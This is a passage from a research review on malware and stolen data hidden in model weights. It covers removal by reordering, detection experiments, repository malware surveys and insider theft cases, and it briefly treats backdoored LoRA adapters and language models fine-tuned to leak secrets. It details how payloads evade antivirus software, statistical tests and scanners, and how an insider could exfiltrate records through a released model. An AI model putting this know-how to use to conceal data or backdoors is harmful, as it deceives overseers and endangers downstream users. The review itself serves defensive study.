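### Removing payloads by reordering

Most hiding methods depend on position, because the receiver has to know which weights to read and in what order. If a defender reorders a network's units, the network works as before, but the receiver reads the wrong weights. Error correction helps little, because it can repair scattered errors but not a message in which almost everything is in the wrong place. After reordering, MaleficNet's pattern no longer lines up with the weights it changed, so the tiny changes cancel out like everything else.

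Gilkarov and Dubin tested shuffling with their tool NeuPerm on 46 image classifiers and 9 copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, all carrying malware they had hidden with MaleficNet. Shuffling left the accuracy of three of the four classifier designs unchanged and lowered the fourth's by 0.002 points. The language model's score on a reading test went from 18.09 to 18.01, well within the variation between runs. That test is a poor gauge of damage, though, since the score rose to 22 when they added a moderate amount of noise instead of shuffling.

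They measured the signal-to-noise ratio but did not try to read the payloads after shuffling. According to the MaleficNet team, the ratio must be at least 1 for a payload to be readable. Shuffling lowered it from between 1 and 8 to between −9 and −56 in the classifiers. In Llama-3.2-1B it fell from about 7 to between −0.9 and −2.1, which is much closer to that threshold.

One likely reason is that NeuPerm moves only about 60% of Llama-3.2-1B's weights, compared with 76% to 100% in the classifiers. Gilkarov and Dubin found that it had to move at least 40% to defeat MaleficNet. Their mathematical guarantee also assumes that the payload is too big to fit in the weights that don't move. Llama-3.2-1B has about 600 million of these, which could hold 75 MB at one bit each, so the guarantee does not cover ordinary malware in that model.

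Wood and Stringer hid payloads in one group of TinyLlama's weights at a time, either the embeddings (the table that turns each word into numbers), the attention layers (which relate words to one another) or the feed-forward layers. They then shuffled the model with either NeuPerm or their own method and checked directly whether they could still read the payload. The table shows how often NeuPerm removed the payload.

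| Payload | Embeddings | Attention | Feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaleficNet, small | 0% | 77% | 100% |
| Low-order bits, small | 0% | 77% | 100% |
| Low-order bits, full matrix | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| Signs of weights | 0% | 98% | 100% |

Wood and Stringer's method removed the payload in 100% of trials in every group. NeuPerm removed it in 0% of trials in the embeddings because it does not move those weights. Its failures in attention occurred because it shuffles weights in whole blocks. TinyLlama has only four blocks in each attention layer, which can be arranged in 24 orders. In seven of these, at least two blocks stay in place, and MaleficNet's error correction could then rebuild the payload. A small payload in the low-order bits fits inside one block, which stays in place in 6 of the 24 orders. NeuPerm's guarantee was based on the assumption that each payload bit moves independently,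 but bits in the same block move together.

Wood and Stringer closed both gaps. They reorder the main channels that run through the whole model, which also moves the embeddings, and they use only shuffles in which every unit changes place. Removing a payload stored in the ordering itself requires another shuffle inside each feed-forward layer. After they applied both shuffles to a copy of Mistral 7B in which they had hidden an animated image, the image could no longer be recovered.

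Reordering slightly changes a language model's outputs, because a computer rounds after each addition and adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. Wood and Stringer ran the original and shuffled models on 500 sentences from Wikipedia and compared their predictions for each next word. The most likely word was the same at 98.8% of positions in TinyLlama, 98.7% in Mistral 7B and 97.1% in gpt-oss-20b. With the mildest 8-bit quantisation they tried, the most likely word matched the original model's at 97.6% of positions in TinyLlama and 98.4% in Mistral 7B. When they ran TinyLlama in FP32 instead of BF16, the agreement between the original and shuffled models rose to 100.00%, which confirms that rounding caused the differences.

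Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues use another version of reordering that leaves neighbouring layers unchanged. They shuffle each layer separately and add a step that puts its outputs back in order before the next layer uses them. This destroyed the MaleficNet payload in all five ResNets without any loss of accuracy, but the networks took 26% to 48% longer to run. Shuffling fewer layers reduces the delay. Moving about a quarter of the weights was enough to corrupt the payload in the larger networks, while the smaller ones needed about three quarters. The team still recommends moving as many weights as possible, because someone might be able to rebuild a partly damaged payload.

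### What each method covers and what it costs

The table compares the published methods on three classes of payload. "Untested" means that none of these studies tried that combination.

| Method | Removes low-order payloads? | Removes MaleficNet payloads? | Removes payloads in the ordering? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting low-order bits | Yes, in the layers it covers | Untested | Untested | Almost none in FP32, unknown in shorter formats |
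| Quantisation | Yes | No, in *MEASER*'s tests | Untested, but likely | Slightly different answers, and some accuracy at 4 bits |
| Fine-tuning | Mostly | Rarely | Untested | Trusted data and computing time |
| Random noise | Partly | Only at ruinous strength | Untested | Accuracy, if the noise is strong |
| Reordering every weight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slightly different answers, and a new tool for each model design |

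Reordering every weight removes the widest range of hidden data, including data stored in the signs of weights. But Wood and Stringer ran most of these trials on one small language model. They did not include the new type of payload from *MEASER*, and *MEASER* did not test reordering. Like overwriting, reordering leaves memorised answers in place.

Having to build a new tool for each model design is a burden. For example, gpt-oss has extra weights that the general method does not reach, so Wood and Stringer had to add shuffles of its experts and attention blocks. Their tool also has to read the weights without running any code packaged with them, since malicious code could act before the cleaning starts. They suggest doing this in a sandbox, an isolated environment where such code can do little harm.

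Every method in the table also changes the file's cryptographic hash, a short string that comes out completely different if even one bit of the file changes. Many developers publish a hash of each file so that users can check that they have an exact copy. Even reordering the weights, which leaves their values the same, changes the hash because it alters the order of the bytes. Someone who later checks the cleaned file against the developer's hash cannot tell whether it was cleaned or tampered with.

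A defender can check the original file's hash, clean the file, and then record a new hash together with the tool and settings used. If the original hash matches, nobody altered the file after the developer published the hash, so cleaning protects only against the developer or someone who tampered with the model before release. If the file is a stranger's fine-tuned version, a matching hash means only that the file arrived intact, so cleaning is more valuable.

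GrayShield computes its pattern from a secret key and a label for the release, so anyone who has both can produce the same cleaned file again. With a random shuffle, the defender would have to save the order or the random seed that generated it.

Exact answers are harder to preserve. If a model always writes its most likely next word, and cleaning changes that word at random in 1.25% of positions, as in TinyLlama, a 500-word answer would stay identical only about once in 500 tries. Most of these changes are probably harmless, because they tend to occur where two words were almost equally likely. But an auditor who checks a deployed model by replaying old prompts would see mismatches in almost all answers of this length, and would need to compare average scores instead or run both versions at higher precision.

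Cleaning also destroys evidence, because after a complete overwrite no one can tell from the cleaned file whether it ever held a payload. A company that suspects an insider should therefore store an untouched copy before cleaning the model.

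## Experiments on detecting hidden data from the weights alone

An untouched copy of a suspect model is useful as evidence only if someone can tell whether it contains a payload. In most of these experiments, the inspector must decide whether the file has been altered, using the weights but not the sender's key or the original model.

A detector's performance can be measured by its sensitivity, the share of altered files that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of clean files that it flags. Many studies instead report accuracy, the share of all files that the detector labels correctly, which depends on the mix of files in the test. If three quarters of the files are altered, a detector that flags every file is 75% accurate.

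Researchers build detectors in two ways. In supervised detection, they hide data in copies of clean models and train a classifier to tell the altered files from the clean ones. The classifier learns whatever separates these two groups, so it may miss data hidden in a different way. In unsupervised detection, researchers use only clean models, measure how much they vary, and flag any file outside the normal range. This requires no guess about the hiding method, but it also flags clean models that are unusual.

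### The first detector

Gilkarov and Dubin tried both approaches in 2023. They used four collections of tiny image classifiers with about 2,000 weights each. All the models in a collection had the same design and classified the same type of image, which was CIFAR-10 photographs, STL-10 photographs, handwritten digits or house numbers. The STL-10 collection held about 50,000 models. They made 23 altered versions of each collection, overwriting one low-order bit of every weight with malware in the first version, two in the second, and so on up to all 23 fraction bits.

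Gilkarov and Dubin described each model to the classifier in three ways. The first used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on clean models should rebuild them well and altered ones badly, so the rebuilding error gives a single warning score for each file. The second used gradients, which show how training would adjust each weight. They gave every model the same blank input and checked whether each model's gradients resembled those of its neighbours. The third was the list of weights.

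They then trained standard classifiers that combine many decision trees on 80% of the files and tested them on the rest. Half the files were clean, so guessing would score 50%. For each description, the table shows the best classifier's range of accuracy across the four collections.

| Bits overwritten per weight | Rebuilding error | Gradients | Raw weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 85–99% | 90–98% | 100% |
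| 21 | 51–58% | 44–87% | 100% |
| 19 | 47–48% | 12–31% | 99–100% |
| 18 | 46–49% | 12–15% | 86–100% |
| 17 | 47–48% | 10–13% | 39–93% |
| 16 | 47–50% | 10–12% | 16–47% |
| 8 | 43–44% | 10% | 12–15% |

With the raw weights, detection was almost perfect when the payload took up 19 or more bits of each weight, but it failed at 16 bits, which is still half the file. Most of the networks that Mei and Stamp tested lost their accuracy at 19 to 21 bits, about where detection became reliable, so an inspector might notice a payload of that size just by running the model on an ordinary test.

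Scores of 10% to 15% are strange because they are far worse than guessing. They probably result from how Gilkarov and Dubin divided the data. Each model appears twice, once clean and once altered, and the two copies are nearly identical when only a few bits differ. If the clean copy is in the training set, the classifier recognises the altered copy and wrongly calls it clean. With a random split, this would happen for about 80% of the test files, and guessing on the other 20% would give an overall accuracy of 10%, as in the table. Scores based on the rebuilding error, which is only one number per model and too little to identify an individual model, stayed close to 50%. If the split is the cause, an inspector could not get good results by reversing the detector's verdicts, because the low scores depend on having the other copy in the training set. The flaw may also have hidden a weak signal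 at 16 or 17 bits.

Gilkarov and Dubin wrote the same malware into every altered model in a collection, so the classifier could have reached its high scores partly by learning to recognise that particular string of bits. A real sender's payload would be unfamiliar to the classifier, and encryption would make it look different under every key. The experiment does not show how much of the near-perfect result depended on the repeated string.

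Their unsupervised detector flagged any file whose reconstruction error exceeded a limit set slightly above the clean models' average. With all 23 bits overwritten, it was 80% to 89% accurate, but the test contained ten altered models for every three clean ones, so flagging everything would have scored 77%. The published scores imply that the detector flagged about half the clean models in three collections and more than 80% in the fourth. This assumes that the precision and recall labels in the results table are swapped, since the accuracy figures make no sense otherwise. The detector did worse when fewer bits were overwritten.

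Gilkarov and Dubin wanted a single detector for every kind of model, but that did not work well, so they built a separate detector for each design. This approach needs many models of the same design, and nobody has trained thousands of independent copies of a large language model.

### Training on six files

In *Model X-Ray*, Gilkarov and Dubin (2024) addressed the shortage of training data by turning each model into a picture. Each of the four bytes in an FP32 weight becomes a grey pixel between black (0) and white (255). The first bytes of all the weights form one square image, the second bytes form another, and so on. They placed the four squares side by side and shrank the result to 100 by 100 or 256 by 256 pixels. A payload in the lowest eight bits changes only the square made from the last bytes. For a network of 10 million weights, each pixel in the 100 by 100 picture stands for about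 4,000 bytes.

They then used few-shot learning, which trains a classifier on very few examples. An image network learns to place pictures of two clean models close together, and pictures of a clean and an altered model far apart. A new file gets the label of the training examples nearest to it. They compared a simple image network with SRNet, a network that other researchers had designed to find messages hidden in photographs.

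Gilkarov and Dubin trained the detectors on three well-known image classifiers and an altered copy of each. They tested them on five other designs of up to 10 million weights, and on 14 designs of 10 to 100 million weights that carried different malware. On the five smaller designs, SRNet was 100% accurate when the payload took six or more bits per weight. On the larger ones, it was at least 70% accurate at six or more bits and 100% accurate at 16 or more. This is the best evidence so far that a detector can work on designs it has not seen, although two of the five smaller designs were close relatives of the training models.

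Gilkarov and Dubin also claim success in some cases with only 6% of the file overwritten, or two bits per weight. The best accuracy at that level was 55% to 65%, only a little better than guessing.

The test sets were very small. With five designs, each appearing once clean and once altered, one mistake lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. Gilkarov and Dubin repeated the training 50 times, but they used the same test models each time, so the repeats measure only the effect of random starting points. Even a detector that raises no false alarms on the 14 larger clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 19% (at 95% confidence). All the models came from one software library, whose developers had trained them on ImageNet.

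An inspector does not know how many bits a sender has used, so a practical detector has to work for any number. The best single detector, trained on 4-bit payloads, scored about 85% on a measure that gives half its weight to clean files and extra weight to the hardest payloads. A detector with that score could still raise false alarms on up to 30% of clean files.

Encryption might also affect detection. The hiding procedure in this study copies malware into the weights without encrypting it. Program files often contain runs of zeros and repeated patterns, which encrypted data lacks, and these could change the shade or texture of the picture. Gilkarov and Dubin did not test whether their detector relied on such patterns.

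### MaleficNet against antivirus software and statistics

A payload hidden in the low-order bits replaces part of each weight. MaleficNet instead adds a faint signal to the whole value, and Hitaj and colleagues tested whether it could be detected.

Hitaj and colleagues first tested MaleficNet with MetaDefender, a service that runs a file through 32 antivirus engines. Between 62% and 92% of the engines recognised each of six malware files in its original form. At most 14% did when the same files were hidden in other files with an ordinary steganography program, and none did when MaleficNet hid them in a neural network. This is unsurprising, because antivirus software looks for known sequences of bytes, and MaleficNet does not store the malware as a sequence of bytes. Ordinary virus scanning is therefore no substitute for steganalysis, but the test is not evidence that steganalysis would fail.

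Hitaj and colleagues next tested whether the distribution of the weights reveals the malware. They trained ten copies of each network, hid malware in one copy, and compared every pair with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two distributions and calculates whether chance could explain it. Every pair differed significantly, even when both models were clean. Clean models also differed significantly from their fine-tuned versions. The researchers concluded that comparing a model's weight distribution with that of a clean counterpart cannot detect MaleficNet.

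That conclusion holds for this test, which is poorly suited to the purpose. With 23.5 million weights in each network, a gap of about 0.04 percentage points is statistically significant, so two separately trained networks will almost always fail it. The test also ignores the position of each weight and combines its high and low bits into one number. A more specialised test might find something this one can't.

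Hitaj and colleagues also used their knowledge of how MaleficNet works to test for hidden data. Its signal on its own follows a binomial distribution, the bell-like pattern that comes from adding up coin flips, so they checked whether the altered weights did too, and found that they did not. But the signal is much weaker than the weights it is added to, so the total would not look binomial even if the signal were there. A better test would check the weights for a small binomial component, which is harder without knowing their original values.

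*Model X-Ray* includes a small test that suggests the opposite. Gilkarov and Dubin ran detectors trained only on low-order payloads on three clean networks and 13 altered with MaleficNet. The best detector scored 80%. They had trained many detectors, kept those that got at least 60% right on both the clean and the altered files, and reported the best. With only three clean files, a detector could easily get the required two right by luck. SRNet, the stronger network on low-order payloads, had no success on MaleficNet. The result is too weak to show that the method works, but it justifies repeating the test with more files.

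### Comparing a model with a trusted copy

Detection is easy with a reference checkpoint, because even the subtlest payload changes many weights. Gilkarov and Dubin counted the weights that stayed exactly the same after they hid malware, and the number halved with each extra bit used per weight. With one bit per weight, about half the payload bits already match the bits they replace. A 100 KB file stored this way takes up 800,000 weights and changes about 400,000 of them.

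A comparison can also work after harmless changes if the inspector can repeat them. For example, if a company converts a model from FP32 to BF16 before releasing it, the inspector can convert the trusted copy with the same software and check that the results are identical. Any remaining difference could come from a payload, a bug or another legitimate edit, and the comparison does not show which.

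The reference copy has to date from before the tampering. If an employee writes data into the weights during training, the company's master copy contains the payload, and every later copy will match it. A new model has no earlier version to compare with. Training the model again would not provide a reference, because the order of the data, the random starting point and small differences in arithmetic all change the result. Hitaj and colleagues trained ten clean copies with the same settings on the same data, and all had measurably different weights.

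Most models on public repositories are fine-tuned. An inspector often has the base model to compare against, but expects the weights to differ. Fine-tuning can shift a weight about as much as overwriting its last eight bits does, so the inspector cannot tell from the size of one shift what caused it. Hidden data might still leave a pattern across the whole file, but finding it requires knowing what changes fine-tuning normally makes, and these depend on the data and settings used.

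Checking a fine-tuned model for hidden data is easier if the fine-tuning used a LoRA adapter, which leaves the base model frozen and stores its adjustments in a separate file, often of only a few megabytes. The inspector can check the base against a trusted copy, then concentrate on the adapter. The adapter could still hold a customer list, but the inspector has far less to examine.

Having the base model also helps detect a different kind of hidden message. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) covers language models, with 8 to 14 billion weights, fine-tuned to leak secrets through patterns in the text they write. Its detectors run the model, try to read the secret from its internal signals, and compare the result with that of the base model. They raise an alarm only if the result is outside the base model's normal range in every layer they check. Against one version of the attack, two detectors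 each missed one of five models, but together they caught all five. This works because the secret affects what the model does, unlike a file hidden in the low-order bits.

### What weights reveal well

Researchers have had much more success detecting what a model has learned than detecting data hidden in its weights. The UK AI Security Institute wanted to help platforms find adapters that make image generators produce child sexual abuse material, without generating any such images. Uploaders' descriptions are little help. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) surveyed 63,288 image adapters on one large platform and found that fewer than a quarter came with detailed training records.

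The team trained only harmless adapters. The main collection contained 957, each for one subject from one of seven categories, including faces, birds, textures and satellite images of land. An adapter changes the image generator by adding to its internal signals. For each layer, the team calculated the direction of the strongest addition. It then trained a simple classifier on these directions, without running the adapters or using any images from them.

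The classifier's average score was 0.976. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random adapter from a category above a random one from outside that category, so guessing gives 0.5 and 1 is perfect. When the team shuffled the labels, the score fell to 0.50, as expected if the original result reflected a real signal. The same directions did not reveal the learning rate or other training settings, so the classifier was not relying on differences in how the team had made each group.

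Changing the adapter file did little to hide what the adapter had been trained on. On a set of adapters that differed only in the apparent age of the people in their training pictures, the detector's score was 0.992. It was 0.990 after conversion to 4 bits, and 0.985 after the team added random noise as large as the weights. The score dropped to 0.83 when the adapter showed what it had learned only in response to a secret trigger word. Given 627 adapters that had nothing to do with age, the detector assigned none of them confidently to an age group. Africa and colleagues found two moderately effective ways of evading it, but withheld the details. Each detector works for only one base model, and they have not tested any on the illegal material itself.

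Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, detected backdoors in language model adapters using 20 numbers calculated from one layer of each adapter. Most of these numbers measure the size of the adapter's changes and how concentrated they are in a few directions. A backdoor teaches the model one simple rule, such as answering "HACKED" whenever a certain word appears, so its changes tend to be concentrated. For each of three model families, the team trained a detector on 500 adapters and tested it on 50 clean and 50 backdoored ones, all of which it classified correctly.

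The perfect scores are less general than they look. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used the same two trigger phrases in training and testing, and assumed that the attacker did not adapt to the detector. They also found that the overall size of an adapter's changes was one of the weakest clues, but in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), simple measures of size perfectly separated backdoored from clean adapters for a model with 1.5 billion weights. Which clues reveal a backdoor apparently depends on how the adapters were made, so a detector that works on one team's collection may fail on another's.

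Adapters that learn the same subject have to change the model in similar ways to produce similar pictures, and a classifier can learn what those changes have in common. An adapter cannot lose this pattern without also losing its ability to draw the subject, which is why noise and rounding had so little effect. Finding an encrypted payload is a different task because two encrypted copies of the same customer list share no pattern if the keys differ. The payload does nothing for the model, so an inspector can only look for small differences between the altered bits and the bits that training would have left.

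Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) divides a language model into its weights and the code that runs them, and treats tampering with the code as a well-understood risk. Hidden malware doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is code stored in the weights as data. A detector that looks for bad behaviour in the model would miss it, because the malware doesn't make the model behave badly.

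### Rare payloads and false alarms

A detector with a low error rate can still be useless if payloads are rare. Suppose a repository holds a million model files, ten of which carry payloads, and scans them all with a detector that has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. No one has demonstrated a detector that accurate on varied models.

| | Files | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a payload | 10 | about 10 |
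| Clean | 999,990 | about 10,000 |

The repository would have to investigate about 10,000 flagged files to find ten that contain hidden data, and for most of them it would have no reference checkpoint that could show whether the detector was right. If it removed every flagged file instead, uploaders of innocent models would have good reason to complain.

Better sensitivity would hardly help, since the detector already finds nearly all the payloads. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.001% before half the alarms were real. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing about 300,000 clean files without a false alarm, compared with about 300 for a rate of 1%. The largest test of unfamiliar designs in *Model X-Ray* used 14 clean files.

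The same detector is much more useful when there is already reason for suspicion. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company has evidence pointing to an employee and thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular file contains stolen data. If the detector flags that file, the chance rises to 92%. That would justify a closer investigation, though probably not an accusation. A repository with a million unknown files might do better to clean them all.

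### Language models and other gaps

No published detector appears to reliably find hidden data in the weights of large language models. In the most notable direct attempt, *MEASER* tried the 2023 method on its own payloads and could not detect them. This is weak evidence about whether detection is possible, because the method was designed for FP32 networks of 2,000 weights and the payloads were built to escape notice.

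The team also argues that extracting features for such a detector from billions of weights would take too much computing power. That is true of a classifier that treats every weight as a separate input, but less convincing for a detector that only summarises the weights. One pass through the file is enough to count how often each low-order bit is 0 or to draw a picture like the ones in *Model X-Ray*. The shortage of comparable clean models is a bigger obstacle.

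The BF16 format could make hidden data easier to detect. Its lowest fraction bit corresponds to the 17th-lowest in FP32, and the 2023 detector began to work when payloads reached the 17th or 18th. If that result carried over, even a shallow payload in a BF16 model would be deep enough to detect. It might not, because large language models differ greatly from the tiny classifiers in that study, and a sender with billions of weights can leave most of them unchanged. *Model X-Ray* covers only FP32 image networks, and Gilkarov and Dubin leave 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights to future work.

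Wood and Stringer know of no general scanner that could read payloads stored in the order of a network's units, and they argue that a secret key makes such a payload impossible to detect without a reference.

A convincing test on language models would need encrypted payloads of many sizes, several number formats and a large, varied set of clean files. Hugging Face could supply many clean files, but most would not be independent. Over 99% of the models Wang and colleagues counted were fine-tuned versions of others, which leaves at most about 4,500 that were not. A detector could correctly pass hundreds of thousands of fine-tuned models just by learning to recognize a few popular base models, and still raise a false alarm on a new model trained from scratch.

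## What has been found on public model repositories

Hugging Face hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026 (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*), up from the 555,755 that Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli listed in March 2024 for their survey (2024, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*). Each model has a public folder, called a repository, that usually contains one or more checkpoints and a settings file describing the network's design, and sometimes Python code. Anyone with an account can create a repository, and a developer can download and load a model with a line or two of code. Users add thousands of models a day, too many for anyone to review by hand.

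### Files that can run code

Many checkpoints use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, which can call almost any Python function with inputs that the file's author chose, so loading a stranger's pickle is much like running their program. In 2022 Hugging Face released an alternative, safetensors, which stores only the weight values and a short description of how to arrange them, so loading a safetensors file doesn't run any code from it.

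Hiding data in weights is a different problem from putting malicious code in a pickle. A malicious pickle can hold ordinary weights, or none at all. A safetensors file can't run code, but the low-order bits of its weights can hold a customer list as easily as those of any other file. Converting a pickle to safetensors at the same precision removes the instructions but copies the weights exactly, along with any payload in them. An attacker can combine the two techniques by hiding malware in the weights and using code in the pickle to extract it.

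Pickle is much rarer in new models than in old ones. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, found pickle files in about 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found them in 9.3% (929 of 10,023) of the popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Older models are still in use. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickles, and people who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle beside it.

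PyTorch, the most common software for building models, has by default run only pickle instructions on an approved list since version 2.6, released in January 2025. This also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles, and 219 contained a model that PyTorch couldn't load under the new rule. Users of those models have to relax the rule or find another way to load the file.

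Some new model designs also need their own Python code, which runs on the user's computer if the user turns on a setting to trust it. A safe weight format does not protect against this code, because the code is in separate files. Siddiq and colleagues, who give DeepSeek-R1 as an example, studied around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five platforms.

### What the surveys counted

Casey and colleagues downloaded 4,023 of the most popular repositories on Hugging Face, which contained 22,834 model files. Of these, 9,368 used safetensors and 13,466 (59%) used formats that the researchers classed as unsafe. The unsafe formats included ONNX, which is used to move models between different software, although the instructions they planted in ONNX files ran only if the user took a further step to execute them. Formats built on pickle accounted for 38% of all the model files.

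Casey and colleagues then loaded 12,973 files in an isolated environment and recorded which functions and system operations each one triggered. Their tool flagged 86 files, and they confirmed by hand that 14 were malicious. The other 72 had only opened a network connection to the same computer and closed it again. Nine of the 14 gave an outsider control of a command line on the victim's machine. The other five did little harm. Three opened a web browser and printed a message, one listed the files in a folder and one printed "pwnd!". Some of the people who made the malicious files seem to have been practising. To check for malicious files the tool had missed, Casey and colleagues examined 383 models at random and found none. A sample of that size could still miss malicious files if they made up as much as 0.8% of the total, or about 100 files.

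Later surveys covered many more models. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports that MalHug, a 2024 system that looks for suspicious code in model files and dataset scripts, found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000. Ali and Case's own tool, ModelShield, runs each model and watches for harmful actions, such as reading a password file and sending it to an outside server. They ran it on 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between 25 March and 5 May 2026, then continued on Hugging Face until 19 August.

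| Survey | Scanned | Malicious | Malicious per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues, 2024 | 12,973 files | 14 | 108 |
| MalHug, 2024 | 705,000 models | 91 | 13 |
| Ali and Case, spring 2026 | 145,000 models | 41 | 28 |
| Ali and Case, to August 2026 | 224,164 models | 105 | 47 |

The surveys covered different files and counted different things, so their rates don't show a trend. Casey and colleagues chose popular repositories and included pranks in their count. ModelShield scanned mostly new uploads and counts only actions it classifies as harmful, and it misses some. When Ali and Case ran four other scanners on 10,000 of the models, the scanners flagged 565 in total. Manual checks confirmed that eight were malicious, and ModelShield had detected only five of them, so the true number in the spring survey is probably higher than 41.

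All 41 were on Hugging Face and none were on ModelScope. At the same rate, ModelScope's 30,000 models would have included about 12, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Ali and Case say attackers and security researchers target Hugging Face most often. They classify only four of the 146 malicious models from the two periods as real-world malware, which suggests that many of the others were tests.

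One of the four, which appeared on 27 March, was presented as a version of the language model Qwen2 and opened a connection that let an outsider control the victim's computer. People downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the platform's scanners flagged it. The real model's weights would take up about 300 MB, but this file was 10.2 KB. It contained almost no weights, and the attacker hadn't hidden anything in them.

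None of these surveys tested weight values for hidden data. A model with stolen records in its low-order bits loads and runs normally, so all three teams would have counted it as clean. Malware hidden in weights is easier to catch, at least in principle, because it has to be extracted and run. ModelShield could flag it at that point, wherever the attacker had stored it, but would miss malware that stayed inactive during the test, which took a median of 12.3 seconds per model.

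### What the scanners inspect

Hugging Face is the only major hub with built-in scanners, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the platform scans every file each time someone changes a repository. It uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that Cisco has since adapted to model files. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a second check, which lists the outside functions that a pickle file imports and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face warns that this check is "not 100% foolproof".

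Security companies add their own checks. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page for JFrog describes a scanner that analyses any code it finds in a model file. The equivalent page for Protect AI describes Guardian, which looks for attacks through pickle and other formats. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that Guardian has scanned four million models, but this count does not show how many attacks it missed. VirusTotal (2025), a service that combines many antivirus engines, also connected its results to Hugging Face and was adding specialised tools for risky model formats.

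The labels that users see are not very informative, even about code. Qin and colleagues found valid scan results for 8,859 pickle files, of which Hugging Face labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Another 685 pickles had no valid result. Qin and colleagues classed all 21 "unsafe" files as benign. Kellas and colleagues describe a harmless model for finding names in English text, with over a million downloads, that carries a warning about suspicious functions. They had to read the source code of the software that made it to establish that it was safe. Few users will do that, and people who see many false warnings learn to ignore them.

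Hugging Face's documentation does not describe any test of the weight values, and Foundjem and colleagues state that public repositories distribute checkpoints without inspecting them. A "safe" label therefore means only that the scanners found no known malware or suspicious code, and the weights may still contain hidden data.

Microsoft scans its highest-visibility models before release, and one of its checks analyses "layers, components, and tensors" (tensors are the arrays that hold the weights) for tampering or corruption. If this check compares a model with the developer's original, it would miss a payload that was already in the original. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the check detects hidden payloads.

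ModelAudit, a scanner that users run themselves, comes closer. Promptfoo lists a "weight_distribution" scanner among ModelAudit's components, and the tool's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, mentions "suspicious weight patterns" as possible signs of a backdoor. Payloads in the low-order bits are harder to spot this way because they barely change the distribution of the weights. Ali and Case also found that ModelAudit flagged 91 of 252 harmless models, though they attribute these false alarms to its checks on code and software versions, not to the weight scanner.

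### Public demonstrations and the search for a real case

Methods for hiding malware in weights have been public outside universities for years. *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware* (Wickens, Janus and Bonner, December 2022) demonstrated one for the AI security company HiddenLayer, and ONNXStego, a hobbyist project, followed in 2026. HiddenLayer sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to make them look easy and urgent. Its demonstration is good evidence that people outside research had access to the method, but not that anyone has used it against a victim.

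None of the surveys reports a real attack or leak that used data hidden in weight values, and no publicly confirmed case appears in the research. Wood and Stringer note that real attacks have typically kept their payloads outside the weights, and they cite only research for payloads inside them. Foundjem and colleagues argue that "real-world incidents confirm the urgency" of the threat, citing a malicious software package that imitated part of PyTorch in 2022 and Casey's 14 files, which ran ordinary code on loading. Both are real attacks on people who download AI software, but neither involved steganography.

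The lack of reported cases is weaker evidence of absence for data hidden in weights than it would be for malicious pickles. Several companies and research groups look for malicious pickles and keep finding them. No hub is known to search weight values for hidden data, and no published detector does so reliably for large language models. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 1% chance of somebody noticing and reporting each real case. With 50 cases in the world, there would still be a 60% chance of no reports. With 500, the chance would be under 1%. At that rate of discovery, the lack of reports would be good evidence against hundreds of cases but weak evidence against dozens.

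The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence about malware than about leaks, because malware eventually does something on a victim's computer, and an investigator can trace it back to the model. This could take a long time. SRI's *A new security threat to AI models* quotes Briland Hitaj, one of MaleficNet's creators, on the possibility that an infected model could spread widely before its payload runs. Still, such attacks are probably rare, since an attacker who can run the extracting code on a victim's machine can usually do the damage directly. The fake Qwen2 model got past the platform's scanners for three days without hiding anything in its weights.

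Neither argument applies to an employee who hides company records in a model before its release. An accomplice downloads the public file, as thousands of other people may do, and extracts the records in private. Nothing needs to run on anyone else's computer, so there is no infection for a victim to notice.

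## Insider theft cases and the routes by which AI secrets leave

No known court case involves an employee who hid company secrets in a model's weights. Prosecutors and companies have accused several people of taking AI secrets, but the alleged methods were much simpler, such as uploading files to a personal cloud account.

### Google's chip documents

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, was for a few months the first person convicted of AI-related economic espionage. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, trial evidence showed that he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents between about May 2022 and April 2023. They described Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. Prosecutors alleged a larger theft of 105 trade secrets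 in over 1,200 documents, totalling more than 14,000 pages, according to The Wire China.

Ding uploaded the documents to his personal Google Cloud account and downloaded them to his personal computer less than two weeks before he resigned in December 2023. Nothing in the Justice Department's account suggests a hidden channel. During the same period, he was founding an AI company in China and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

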